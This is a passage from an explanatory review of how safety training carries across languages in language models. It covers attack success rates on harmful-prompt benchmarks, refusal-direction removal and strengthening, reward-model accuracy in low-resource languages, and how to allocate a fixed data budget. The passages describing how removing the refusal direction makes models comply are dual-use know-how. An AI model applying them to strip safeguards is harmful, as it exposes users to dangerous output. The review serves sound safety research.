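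A few languages gained much less than the average. Apertus improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Its other 14 held-out languages ended at 1.4% on average, so these two account for most of the gap between its trained and held-out languages. Apertus improved far more in the African languages it had trained on, falling from 31.8% to 1.3% in Amharic, from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili. For this model, a language with little text seems to benefit a great deal from having its own training examples.

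The weakness was milder in the other two models. In Zulu, the attack success rate fell from 26.9% to 6.4% for Llama and from 16.7% to 3.2% for Olmo. Even for Apertus, the rate in Hausa fell to zero on prompts that named local people and institutions, though that test set was small. Zulu and Hausa are therefore worth checking after training, and they might need no extra data.

Including a language in the training data didn't guarantee an improvement. Olmo was trained on Amharic, yet its rate of unsafe answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. That rise may rest on very few answers. The researchers left broken answers out of these rates, and they note that at least one language in Olmo's average had fewer than 30 answers they could score. If that language was Amharic, 23.1% could mean 3 unsafe answers out of 13. Alternatively, training may have made Olmo's Amharic more fluent without making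 it refuse.

### A model that may simply refuse more

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a public model trained on the twelve-language European dataset. They describe it as starting from Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B, with its refusals intact. They tested it with the 315 prompts from Deng and colleagues.

The European training appeared to transfer almost perfectly to Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are not in its dataset or closely related to most of the languages that are. Across these three languages, the attack success rate for Llama was 0.0% after this training, compared with 4.3% without it and 1.7% after training on the 44-language mix, which did include Bengali and Swahili.

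Training on twelve European languages seems to protect Bengali speakers better than training that includes Bengali examples, probably because the European model refuses more requests of every kind. Its dataset contains only harmful requests, with refusals as the preferred answers, whereas the 44-language mix also included many harmless requests with helpful answers.

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a small test that partly checks for over-refusal. They gave their models 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and had another model score the results from 1 to 5. Balanced training barely changed the 8B model's correctness score in English (4.67 before, 4.50 after), so it hadn't started refusing everything. In Latvian, the score fell from 1.69 to 1.00. Refusals could explain that drop, but so could bad Latvian or answers in the wrong language. The public model may also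 not be the one they scored. Without an over-refusal rate in Bengali, the near-zero attack success rate there doesn't establish that safety training transferred successfully.

### English alone against a mixture

Other studies tend to favour mixed data over English alone, but the results are less consistent than those from the 44-language experiment.

*AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared English-only SFT with bilingual English and Italian SFT on small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Most of the models started out less safe in Italian than in English. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian data didn't reliably fix this. Bilingual SFT repeatedly did worse than other methods, and instructions in the prompt generally worked better. Italian has plenty of text and is fairly close to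 English, so obscurity of the language doesn't explain these failures. The models' small size and the use of SFT may be part of the reason.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, trained only the parts of each model that seemed most involved in refusing, less than 1% of its parameters. They compared training on English safety data with training on a mixture of English data and its translations. The table gives average attack success rates in percent on MultiJail, the set of harmful prompts from Deng and colleagues, and AdvBench-x, a translated collection of direct harmful requests.

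| Model and test | Before training | English only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 3.80 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.32 | 3.87 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 22.79 | 5.88 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.17 | 23.39 | 8.29 |

The mixture did better in all four comparisons. But it added translations to the English examples, so it was probably also larger, which would make this another case where more languages came with more data.

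The starting figure for Qwen in the last row, 15.17%, is doubtful, so English-only training may not have made the model less safe, as the row suggests. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same untrained model a MultiJail rate of 28.11%, averaged over a somewhat different set of languages. Against that figure, the 23.39% after training would be an improvement. Three other versions of Qwen, trained in slightly different ways, also scored between 23% and 24%. It is more likely that 15.17% is too low than that all of these training methods made the model less safe.

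Miao and colleagues also left one language at a time out of the training mixture for Gemma. Averaged across five languages, the MultiJail rate in the omitted language still fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. Korean improved the most in relative terms, from 10.16% to 1.90%, and Bengali only from 13.02% to 7.30%. As in the 44-language experiment, most of the benefit reached languages without their own examples, but some languages got less of it.

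Miao and colleagues report an average rate of 34.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail before training, while Neuwinger and colleagues report 3.3%. The gap is probably due to their use of different judges. The two averages also cover different languages, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

The studies also report conflicting results for MPO, a method that uses a well-aligned language as a reference for the others. Miao's team found that MPO cut Llama's rate from 34.9% to 6.2%. Neuwinger's team tested a public model trained with MPO and measured 3.9%, slightly worse than the 3.3% without it.

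Safety training can also make a model safer in most languages but less safe in one. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that training with MPO reduced the number of unsafe answers from Llama-3.2-1B in seven of eight languages. In Japanese, for example, the count fell from 149 to 78 out of 313 requests, but in Hebrew it rose from 109 to 135. A developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement and miss the increase in Hebrew.

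One older experiment did hold the total number of training prompts fixed, although it measured the general quality of answers instead of safety. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) separately trained Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages, on 50,000 English prompts, 50,000 divided equally among five languages, and 50,000 spread over all 23. A judge model compared each trained model's answers with those of the original.

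Spreading the data across more languages helped. With DPO, the trained model's average win rate in comparisons rose from 43.3% to 47.0% as the number of languages grew. In languages absent from the training data, the best result rose from 46.3% with English alone to 54.9% with five languages. Each of the five had only 10,000 prompts, so the variety helped more than the 40,000 English prompts it replaced.

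This is the best available evidence about a fixed safety budget, but it is only suggestive. The model already knew all 23 languages well. The rejected answer in each pair was also usually a machine translation, so the models may have learned partly to avoid sounding translated, which can't improve their refusals.

### What predicts transfer

In the only direct comparison of model sizes here, the larger model transferred worse, although researchers often expect the opposite because bigger models know more languages and connect them more closely. After English-only training, the low-resource languages tested by Krasnodębska and colleagues averaged 3.3% in the 8B model and 9.1% in the 70B one. This may be partly because the larger model kept answering in the user's language. The two starting models were also separate community releases, so they may differ in more than size. One pair of models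 isn't enough to conclude that size hurts, but a developer shouldn't assume that a large model needs only English data.

The amount of a language in pretraining seems to be a better guide, at least for the languages with the least text. In the single-language runs, Latvian and French both started near 50%, and training in the other eleven languages lowered Latvian to 17.6% on average and French to 7.0%. Zulu and Hausa fit the same pattern. But Irish, Welsh, Maltese and Icelandic also have little text, and Apertus ended between 1.0% and 1.8% in all four without any safety examples in them. Miao and colleagues suggested that Nepali might depend more on its own examples because pretraining includes little of it. When they left those examples out, however, Nepali's MultiJail rate still fell from 13.65% to 2.86%, a larger drop than in Bengali. Having little text is a good reason to test a language,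 but it doesn't reliably predict that transfer will fail.

How closely two languages are related is an even weaker guide to transfer. Krasnodębska and colleagues concluded that safety transfers better between related languages, and some pairs support this: Spanish training left Portuguese at 1.9%, and Portuguese training left Spanish at 2.1%. But Italian ended at 13.4% after French training and 13.9% after Portuguese, compared with 7.0% after Slovenian and 7.2% after Polish. Lithuanian is the closest living relative of Latvian, yet training in Latvian helped Lithuanian less than training in nine of the other ten languages. Czech gained more from French, English and German than from Slovak or Polish.

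Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their held-out languages. Nine of these have a fairly close relative among the 44 training languages, such as Croatian for Bosnian or Hindi for Urdu, and Apertus averaged 1.4% in them after training. It also averaged 1.4% in Armenian, Basque, Georgian, Irish and Welsh, which have no close relative in the training set. Zulu ended at 9.7% even though the training set included a close relative, Swahili. A developer who trained on one language from each family and assumed that its relatives were safe could therefore miss the languages that most need help.

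## Why does safety training reach some languages and miss others?

Neither the amount of text in a language nor the languages most closely related to it reliably predict whether safety training will reach it, so researchers have looked inside the models for a cause. For a model to refuse a dangerous request, the software must split the text into usable tokens, and the model must work out what they mean, recognise the request as harmful, and refuse in response.

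Safety training mostly affects recognition and refusal, so it may not help much where the model can't make sense of the request.

### Tokens and understanding

A tokenizer built mostly from English text keeps common English words whole and breaks words in rarer scripts into many small fragments. This seems to affect Amharic badly. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers read answers from four open models in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. In Amharic, the models often repeated the prompt or produced strings that weren't words, and Qwen2.5 switched to Chinese and Japanese. In Twi, one model copied prompts and inserted Bible verses. Languages whose words are split this way usually have little training text too, so it's hard to tell how much damage the splitting does on its own.

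Models also understand low-resource languages less well. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave relevant responses to about 80% of malicious prompts in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones. Newer but much smaller models did worse on a harder test. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a multiple-choice exam in Amharic, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. The models scored between 23% and 35%, when guessing among the four options would give 25%.

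A model can refuse well in a language it seems to know badly. Gemma-2-9B scored 29% on the Swahili exam, yet it refused 86% of harmful Swahili requests and only 1% of harmless ones. Spotting a dangerous request may take much less knowledge than passing an exam. A model can also write a language well and still fail to refuse. Oppong and colleagues describe a fluent, grammatical Swahili answer in which Mistral went along with a harmful request. Mistral evidently understood the request, so the failure came after comprehension.

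### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers called an activation. The refusal direction, introduced earlier, is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts:

r = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) over harmful prompts − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over harmless prompts

Here h(x) is the activation for prompt x at a chosen layer and token, and |H| and |N| are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. To score a new prompt, researchers measure how far its activation lies along r:

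s(x) = h(x) · r / ‖r‖

A higher score usually goes with a refusal. Researchers can also strengthen the direction instead of deleting it, which makes the model refuse more.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction found in one language works in others. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages, including German, Thai and Yoruba. Removing the English direction made every model they tested comply with more harmful requests in all 14 languages. Directions found in German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

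English-only safety training often helps speakers of other languages, plausibly because it strengthens refusal along a shared direction, which would benefit every language that uses that direction. *LASA* adds some support, having found intermediate layers where activations depend more on a text's meaning than on its language. Both this result and the finding of a shared refusal direction come from probing trained models, so they don't show directly how the sharing develops during training.

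Yoruba was the exception, with Llama-3.1-8B complying with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma-2-9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Yoruba was the only language in the set with very little text, so it may be a special case.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table's middle column gives the model's compliance with harmful requests in each language, and the last column gives its compliance with harmful English requests after Ivanova removed the refusal direction found in that language.

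| Source of the direction | Compliance in that language (%) | English compliance after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 93.2 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 33.2 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 5.9 |

The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses don't work reliably in any language. That is a little too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. The method also keeps only harmful prompts that the model tends to refuse. Tajik and Bashkir may have had few of these, which would make their directions noisy.

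Strengthening the English refusal direction also lowered compliance in the other languages, from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse Tajik requests, but they usually don't produce a strong enough signal by themselves. Ivanova tested only one model and relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations, so the exact figures may not carry over.

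### Where the chain breaks

Researchers disagree about why the signal is too weak. One explanation is that the model represents harmful and harmless requests too similarly. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* supports this with tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly in low-resource languages than in English, and the size of this gap correlated strongly with attack success.

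Wang and colleagues also blame poor separation, but their measurements fit that explanation badly. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. For Llama, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. If poor separation were the cause, Llama should comply with harmful requests most often in German, but it complied with only 3.5% of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's score is high because its harmful prompts form a compact cluster. Ivanova's scores match behaviour much better, falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

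Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages and argue that the models often detect that a request is harmful but fail to refuse it. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

The researchers then scored every prompt along a direction they had found using only the high-resource languages. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would happen half the time by chance. In most languages, the harmful prompt scored higher more than 85% of the time, including in some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

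However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores overall. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model refuses when the score passes 6. Harmful English prompts average 9 and harmless ones 2, while in Khmer the averages are 5 and 1. The two kinds of prompt are still easy to tell apart in Khmer, but most of the harmful ones score below 6, so the model doesn't refuse them.

This partly reconciles the two explanations, because the distance between harmful and harmless prompts can shrink while their order stays mostly the same. Aziz and colleagues tested whether a small correction is enough to restore refusal. They added a detector that reads the model's activations and strengthens the refusal signal when a prompt looks harmful. They trained it on high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. The table gives the percentage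 of harmful requests refused before and after this correction.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9 → 56.6 | 86.2 → 96.7 | 38.6 → 53.7 |
| Amharic | 4.4 → 32.2 | 72.7 → 91.6 | 9.8 → 32.3 |
| Burmese | 29.5 → 51.0 | 54.9 → 85.1 | 40.2 → 46.7 |
| Khmer | 31.1 → 74.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 44.8 → 58.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 → 74.7 | 67.0 → 90.2 | 40.9 → 64.2 |
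| Yoruba | 43.5 → 87.2 | 66.6 → 90.4 | 20.8 → 32.7 |

The average rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. These rates are probably a little too high, because the judge model misclassified answers as refusals more often than it misclassified refusals as answers.

A third of harmful requests still got through. In Gemma, the detector had failed to flag 94% of those requests, so most of the remaining failures look like failures to recognize harm. In Qwen, it had flagged 68% of them, but the stronger signal still didn't produce a refusal. The gap between detection and refusal was widest for Qwen in Amharic, where the detector flagged 84% of harmful requests, but more than half of all harmful requests were flagged but not refused. The paper's title is too sweeping, because the point of failure depends on the model as well as the language.

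### A conflict over African languages

The results from Oppong and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this. They measured how much of the English refusal direction survives in another language:

retained share = 100 × (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

The result is 100% when the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the other language contains the whole English direction, and zero when the two are unrelated. For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, it was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. For Amharic in Llama it was −7%, so harmful prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones along the English direction. Aziz and colleagues could usually tell the two kinds of prompt apart in the same languages and model families, although this result implies that a detector based on the English direction should be useless in Amharic.

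The choice of layer may explain some of the conflict. Oppong and colleagues report their main results at layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 for Llama because removing the direction there had the largest effect. Ivanova found that the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English signal at layers much later than the one used for the main tests. But Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 for Qwen, so the layer can't explain much of the disagreement about that model.

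The prompts are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues mostly used blunt harmful instructions and compared them with everyday tasks from a separate dataset. Oppong and colleagues started from Do-Not-Answer, an English set that also covers subtler risks such as misinformation and breaches of privacy, and had native speakers correct the translations and write localised versions. When Aziz and colleagues tested their detectors on a set of Indonesian safety prompts, the detectors also made most of their mistakes on privacy, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. Harmful requests may be recognisable across languages only when they are blunt.

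Differences in topic and wording could also make the detector look better than it is. If the harmful prompts are about weapons and the harmless ones are about recipes, a detector can separate them without recognising harm. A stronger test would use harmful and harmless prompts with nearly identical wording, like the pairs that Neuwinger and colleagues built for their training data.

Despite the low retained shares, Oppong and colleagues also think the models understand the requests but fail to connect them to refusal. They point out that literal and localised prompts had very similar activation differences within each language, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95 (1 means the same direction). This is weak evidence of understanding, because the researchers subtracted the same safe prompts from both versions, which makes the differences look more alike. The fluent harmful answer in Swahili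 is better evidence, but it is only one example.

### Pathways shared with English

Miao and colleagues looked for parts of the network that different languages share. They identified neurons that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers, then linked those in neighbouring layers that activated together or influenced each other. They call these linked neurons a safety pathway. They mapped the pathways for English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Nepali, and found that each of the nine overlapped with the English one.

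To test whether the pathways mattered, the researchers suppressed them and measured attack success again. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, for non-English languages. The random control suppresses a randomly chosen part of the network that is the same size as the shared part.

| Model and test | No change | Random control | Whole pathway | Part shared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
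| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4 | 31.2 | 60.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 41.1 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5 | 32.3 | 82.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 44.1 | 77.4 | 79.0 |

The random control barely changed the rates, so the damage didn't come just from disturbing part of the network. Suppressing only the part shared with English accounted for most of the damage in three of the four comparisons, and more than half in the fourth. For Qwen, suppressing the shared part did more harm than suppressing the whole pathway. The researchers don't explain this result, but it suggests that the pathways don't correspond exactly to how the model refuses.

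Languages whose pathways overlapped more with the English pathway were safer to begin with and lost more safety when the researchers suppressed the shared part. This overlap may explain why English safety training protects some languages much better than others. But more pretraining text could cause both the larger overlap and the better safety, and nine languages are too few to separate these effects.

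### Reward models that barely beat guessing

Even when a model understands a language, reinforcement learning can fail because the reward model scores the answers wrongly.

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two open reward models, chosen because they did well in Hindi, in four other Indian languages. Each test item paired a better answer with a worse one, so guessing would be right half the time. On a safety dataset, the larger model chose correctly 54% of the time in Bodo, 44% in Santali, 48% in Manipuri and 63% in Odia. The smaller one scored between 52% and 54% in all four. In an example about hotwiring cars, a reward model rated the safe answer higher in English and Hindi but the unsafe one higher in Bodo.

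*mR3* (2025) also notes that existing reward models do worse outside English. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues put accuracy in low-resource languages at 49–50% in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*. Their presentation gives no source for that figure, so the measurements in Bodo and Santali are stronger evidence.

At 54% accuracy, 54 of every 100 comparisons move the model toward safer behavior and 46 move it away, a net gain of 8. At 90%, the net gain is 80. Real training is more complicated than this count, but Bodo, at 54%, would need roughly ten times as many comparisons for the same effect. Below 50%, more data would make the model less safe.

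Switching to DPO may not solve this, because developers often use a model to choose or filter the preference pairs, and that model may be just as unreliable in Bodo. SFT on checked answers avoids the problem, but *The Language Barrier* reports that both SFT and reinforcement learning helped little or not at all in low-resource languages, while the same training did help in high-resource ones. Bad reward models can't explain the SFT result, which probably reflects how poorly the models of that time understood low-resource languages. Apertus, a newer model with much broader multilingual pretraining, became far safer in Amharic and Yoruba after training that included them.

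### How far a few examples go

If a model understands a language and only the trigger is too weak, a small share of the budget may be enough. Aziz and colleagues used 64 prompts per language, and as few as one or two of each kind often improved the detector. At 64 prompts each, 200 languages would need 12,800, little more than a third of the twelve-language training set described earlier. But those prompts only adjusted a small detector. The researchers didn't test whether 64 examples would be enough for fine-tuning, which has to change the model itself.

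Some languages may need few or no examples of their own. For Gemma, a detector adjusted with prompts from one low-resource language worked about as well in the other five, scoring 0.91 in both cases on a scale where 1 is perfect. For Qwen, the score fell from 0.84 in the same language to 0.79 in others, and for Llama it fell from 0.80 to 0.63. Llama also became worse at telling harmful from harmless requests when the detector had only high-resource examples, and improved once the detector had some in the target language. A developer using Gemma could probably spread a small budget over a few low-resource languages and rely on transfer for the rest, while one using Llama should expect to pay for examples in each.

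Over-refusal is a particular risk in languages the model barely understands. With the detector, Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 49% of harmless ones, up from 40%. It would probably be better to add ordinary Yoruba text and instructions before adding more safety data.

A developer can't tell from a low refusal rate alone which of these problems a language has. A cheap first check is to have a fluent speaker read the model's answers to about a hundred ordinary questions. If the answers make sense but the model still complies with harmful requests, safety examples in that language are much more likely to be worth the money.

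## Should the budget lower average risk or the risk in the worst-served language?

A developer who knows how much each safety example would help in each language still has to decide whose risk to lower first. Lowering the average user's risk and lowering risk in the worst-served language can require very different splits of the same budget, but there are many splits in between. In the example worked out below, moving data from the best split for the average user towards the hardest language raises average risk very little at first, and only the last few points raise it substantially.

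### How to score a split

Let n_g be the number of safety examples in language g, and let r_g be the risk in that language after training, such as the attack success rate. The n_g add up to a fixed total. The average-case objective is to find the split that makes

Σ w_g r_g

as small as possible, where the weights w_g add up to 1. If w_g is a language's share of users, this sum is the average risk over users. If all languages have the same weight, it is the average risk over languages.

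Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, weighted each language in proportion to s_g^τ, where s_g is its number of speakers and τ lies between 0 and 1. Setting τ = 1 gives an average over speakers, and τ = 0 gives an average over languages. Hindi counts about 111 times as much as Danish when τ = 1, about 11 times as much when τ = 1/2, and the same when τ = 0. They also ranked languages by how much the world would gain from better technology in each. Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish ranked high when τ was high, Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba rose when it was intermediate, and languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri, ranked high when it was low.

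Weighting by users makes the most sense when each unsafe answer harms the person who asked or someone near them. But if a developer counts only current users, a chatbot that works badly in a language can stay that way, because speakers avoid it and their language then gets a small weight and little data. Counting speakers instead of users avoids this. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) does so for Indian languages, and also reports how evenly performance is spread, since the average can be high even when one language gets almost nothing.

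The argument for equal weights is that each language community has its own claim, whatever its size. *UniMax* (2023), a method for choosing pretraining data, defends near-equal shares partly on these grounds but leaves open whether a language is the right unit. Under equal weights, counting each Arabic dialect as a separate language would multiply Arabic's total weight. Differences within a language can also be large. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to those in Kenya.

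The worst-group objective replaces the average with the maximum:

minimise max_g r_g

*Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages* (Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2021) describes lowering risk in the worst-served language as a game in which the developer picks a model and nature then picks the language where that model does worst. This objective fits best when someone actually picks the language, as an attacker can.

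A compromise is to minimise the mean risk in the K worst languages. This is a form of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that Williamson and Menon applied to fairness between groups in *Fairness risk measures* (2019). With K = 1 it is the worst-group objective, and with K equal to the number of languages it is the equal-weight average. Papers usually state a level α instead of K, and the share of groups averaged is α in some papers and 1 − α in others. For 60 equally weighted languages, the six worst correspond to α = 0.9 in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) and to α = 0.1 in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025). Averaging over several languages helps when test results are noisy, because a single unlucky result has less influence on the budget.

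A developer can also set a ceiling c on the risk in every language and look for the cheapest way to meet it:

minimise Σ p_g n_g, subject to r_g ≤ c for every g

Here p_g is the price of one example. If the budget is fixed, the developer can instead minimise the average risk subject to the same ceilings, as Ponti and colleagues did. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) similarly limits the safety loss while training improves another skill. Ceilings work well when a developer can say what level of risk is acceptable, and they are easy to publish and check.

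### From an objective to a split

To turn these objectives into numbers of examples, a developer needs to know how risk falls as data grow. Suppose that

r_g = b_g · n_g^(−a)

where b_g measures how hard the language is and a measures how quickly more data help. This is an illustration, not a fitted law. Nobody seems to have measured such curves for refusals across many languages, and the formula makes no sense for very small n, where it gives risks above 100%.

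For the average-case objective, the best split is one where moving an example from one language to another no longer helps. One more example in language g lowers the weighted average by about a·w_g·b_g·n_g^(−(1+a)), so this quantity has to be the same in every language. Solving for n_g gives

n_g proportional to (w_g · b_g)^(1/(1+a))

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, derived the same rule for groups of people in a training set.

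For the worst-group objective, the best split makes the risk equal everywhere, because otherwise the developer could take an example from a safer language and give it to the worst one. Setting b_g·n_g^(−a) to the same value in every language gives

n_g proportional to b_g^(1/a)

If the budget is set to lower the risk in the worst-served language, the number of users no longer affects the split, so a language with a thousand speakers gets as much data as an equally hard one with a hundred million.

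The table compares six ways to divide 9,000 examples among three invented languages, with a = 1/2. Language A has 70% of users and b = 1, B has 25% and b = 2, and C has 5% and b = 4.

| How the developer divides the data | Examples in A / B / C | Risk in A / B / C (%) | Average over users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to users | 6,300 / 2,250 / 450 | 1.3 / 4.2 / 18.9 | 2.9 |
| Lowest user-weighted average | 4,031 / 3,221 / 1,748 | 1.6 / 3.5 / 9.6 | 2.5 |
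| Equal numbers | 3,000 / 3,000 / 3,000 | 1.8 / 3.7 / 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Lowest equal-weight average | 1,762 / 2,797 / 4,441 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Lowest mean of the worst two | 728 / 2,911 / 5,361 | 3.7 / 3.7 / 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Lowest worst-language risk | 429 / 1,714 / 6,857 | 4.8 / 4.8 / 4.8 | 4.8 |

Dividing the data in proportion to users is a poor choice even for the average user. It gives C only 450 examples, so adding one in C lowers average risk more than adding one in A, even though C has few users. Rolf and colleagues proved a more general result that if all groups are equally hard, the split with the lowest average risk gives every group of below-average size at least its share of the population, and usually more.

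The average risk barely changes across a wide range of splits. Moving from the split with the lowest average risk to an equal split raises the average by about 0.1 points and lowers C's risk by 2.3 points. Rolf and colleagues found similarly in real data that average error stayed nearly flat over a broad middle range of splits, while the errors of individual groups changed considerably.

As C gets more protection, the average risk rises slowly at first and then steeply. If the developer minimises average risk while keeping every language's risk at or below 7%, the average is 2.6%. With a ceiling of 6% it is 2.8%, and with a ceiling of 5% it is 3.7%. No split of 9,000 examples gets every language below 4.8%. A ceiling of 2.5% would take 33,600 examples, since halving the ceiling quadruples the data needed when a = 1/2.

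Prices also affect the two main objectives differently. If an example in C costs three times as much as one in A or B, the average-case split buys about half as many examples in C, relative to A and B, as it would at equal prices. The worst-group split keeps the same proportions and buys fewer examples in every language.

The worst-group split depends heavily on a, which nobody knows for safety training. Lowering a from 0.5 to 0.2 changes that split to about 9 examples for A, 272 for B and 8,719 for C, while the average-case split changes only to about 4,270, 3,226 and 1,503. Low values are realistic, since Rolf and colleagues fitted similar curves to five prediction tasks, including skin-lesion images and book reviews, and estimated values of a from about 0.02 to 0.54.

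They also tried to estimate the worst-group split from a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews in each of two genres. For a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten random pilots. On average, these splits still gave a lower worst-group error than equal or proportional ones, but a developer who runs only one pilot could get a split from anywhere in that range.

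Minimizing risk in the worst-served language is also difficult in practice. At the optimum all the languages tie, so a few examples can change which one is worst. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) points out that the objective has no well-defined slope where the worst group changes, which makes it hard to improve a split step by step. In that paper's experiments, optimizing average risk instead led to comparable allocations.

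### How transfer changes the example

So far, examples in one language have had no effect on the others. Suppose instead that each example in A counts as 0.5 of an example in B and 0.05 of one in C, with no transfer in other directions. The amount of data that effectively protects each language is then

A: n_A
B: n_B + 0.5 n_A
C: n_C + 0.05 n_A

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 774 training experiments, applies the same method to pretraining, counting text in other languages at fitted fractions of its full value. When the languages that most often appeared alongside the target were given separate fractions, the formula explained 82% of the variation in unseen language mixtures, up from 66%. The formula predicts how well a model predicts text, so it supports the general form but not any particular number for safety.

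With these transfer rates, putting all 9,000 examples in A gives an average risk of 2.4%, slightly lower than the best average without transfer, but leaves the risk in C at 18.9%. A developer who looked only at the average could easily conclude that English-only training was good enough.

The average risk is lowest, at 2.1%, with 7,418 examples in A, none in B and 1,582 in C. The risk in C is then 9.1%. B gets no examples of its own because each example in A counts in full for the 70% of users who speak A and at half value for the 25% who speak B. If transfer from A to B were a little weaker, B would get some data too. Even without its own examples, B has a risk of 3.3%, compared with 3.5% under the original average-case split.

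The worst-group split hardly changes. It becomes 440 examples in A, 1,540 in B and 7,020 in C, and the risk is still 4.8% in all three languages. A is so easy that it needs few examples, and at a transfer rate of 0.05, its 440 are equivalent to 22 examples in C. Adding more data to A would be a wasteful way to protect C, because an example in C counts twenty times as much. Even if the transfer rate from A to C were 0.5, the risk would fall only to 4.7%.

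An example in A might help C more than an example in C does, as Krasnodębska and colleagues found with English and Latvian in their smaller model. If so, the worst-group objective would also favour A, and the two objectives would largely agree.

### Everyday harm adds up over users

Most unsafe answers involve things like encouraging someone to stop taking medicine, helping a jealous partner track a phone or writing a convincing scam message, rather than weapons. Twice as many such answers do roughly twice as much harm, so the total harm depends on how many people use each language.

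Suppose users send a million harmful requests, divided among the three languages in proportion to each language's number of users. Without transfer, the model gives about 24,600 unsafe answers under the average-case split and 48,300 under the worst-group split. Switching to the worst-group split prevents about 2,400 unsafe answers in C but adds about 26,100 in A and B.

An unsafe answer may do more harm in C, for example if its speakers have fewer doctors or crisis lines to turn to. The developer can account for this by multiplying each language's weight by the harm a typical unsafe answer does there. But for the worst-group split to give the lowest total harm in this example, an unsafe answer would have to be 224 times as harmful in C as in A, and about 11 times as harmful in B as in A. Differences in access to help could justify moving some data to C, but they are unlikely to make an unsafe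 answer there 224 times as harmful.

### Attackers can choose the language

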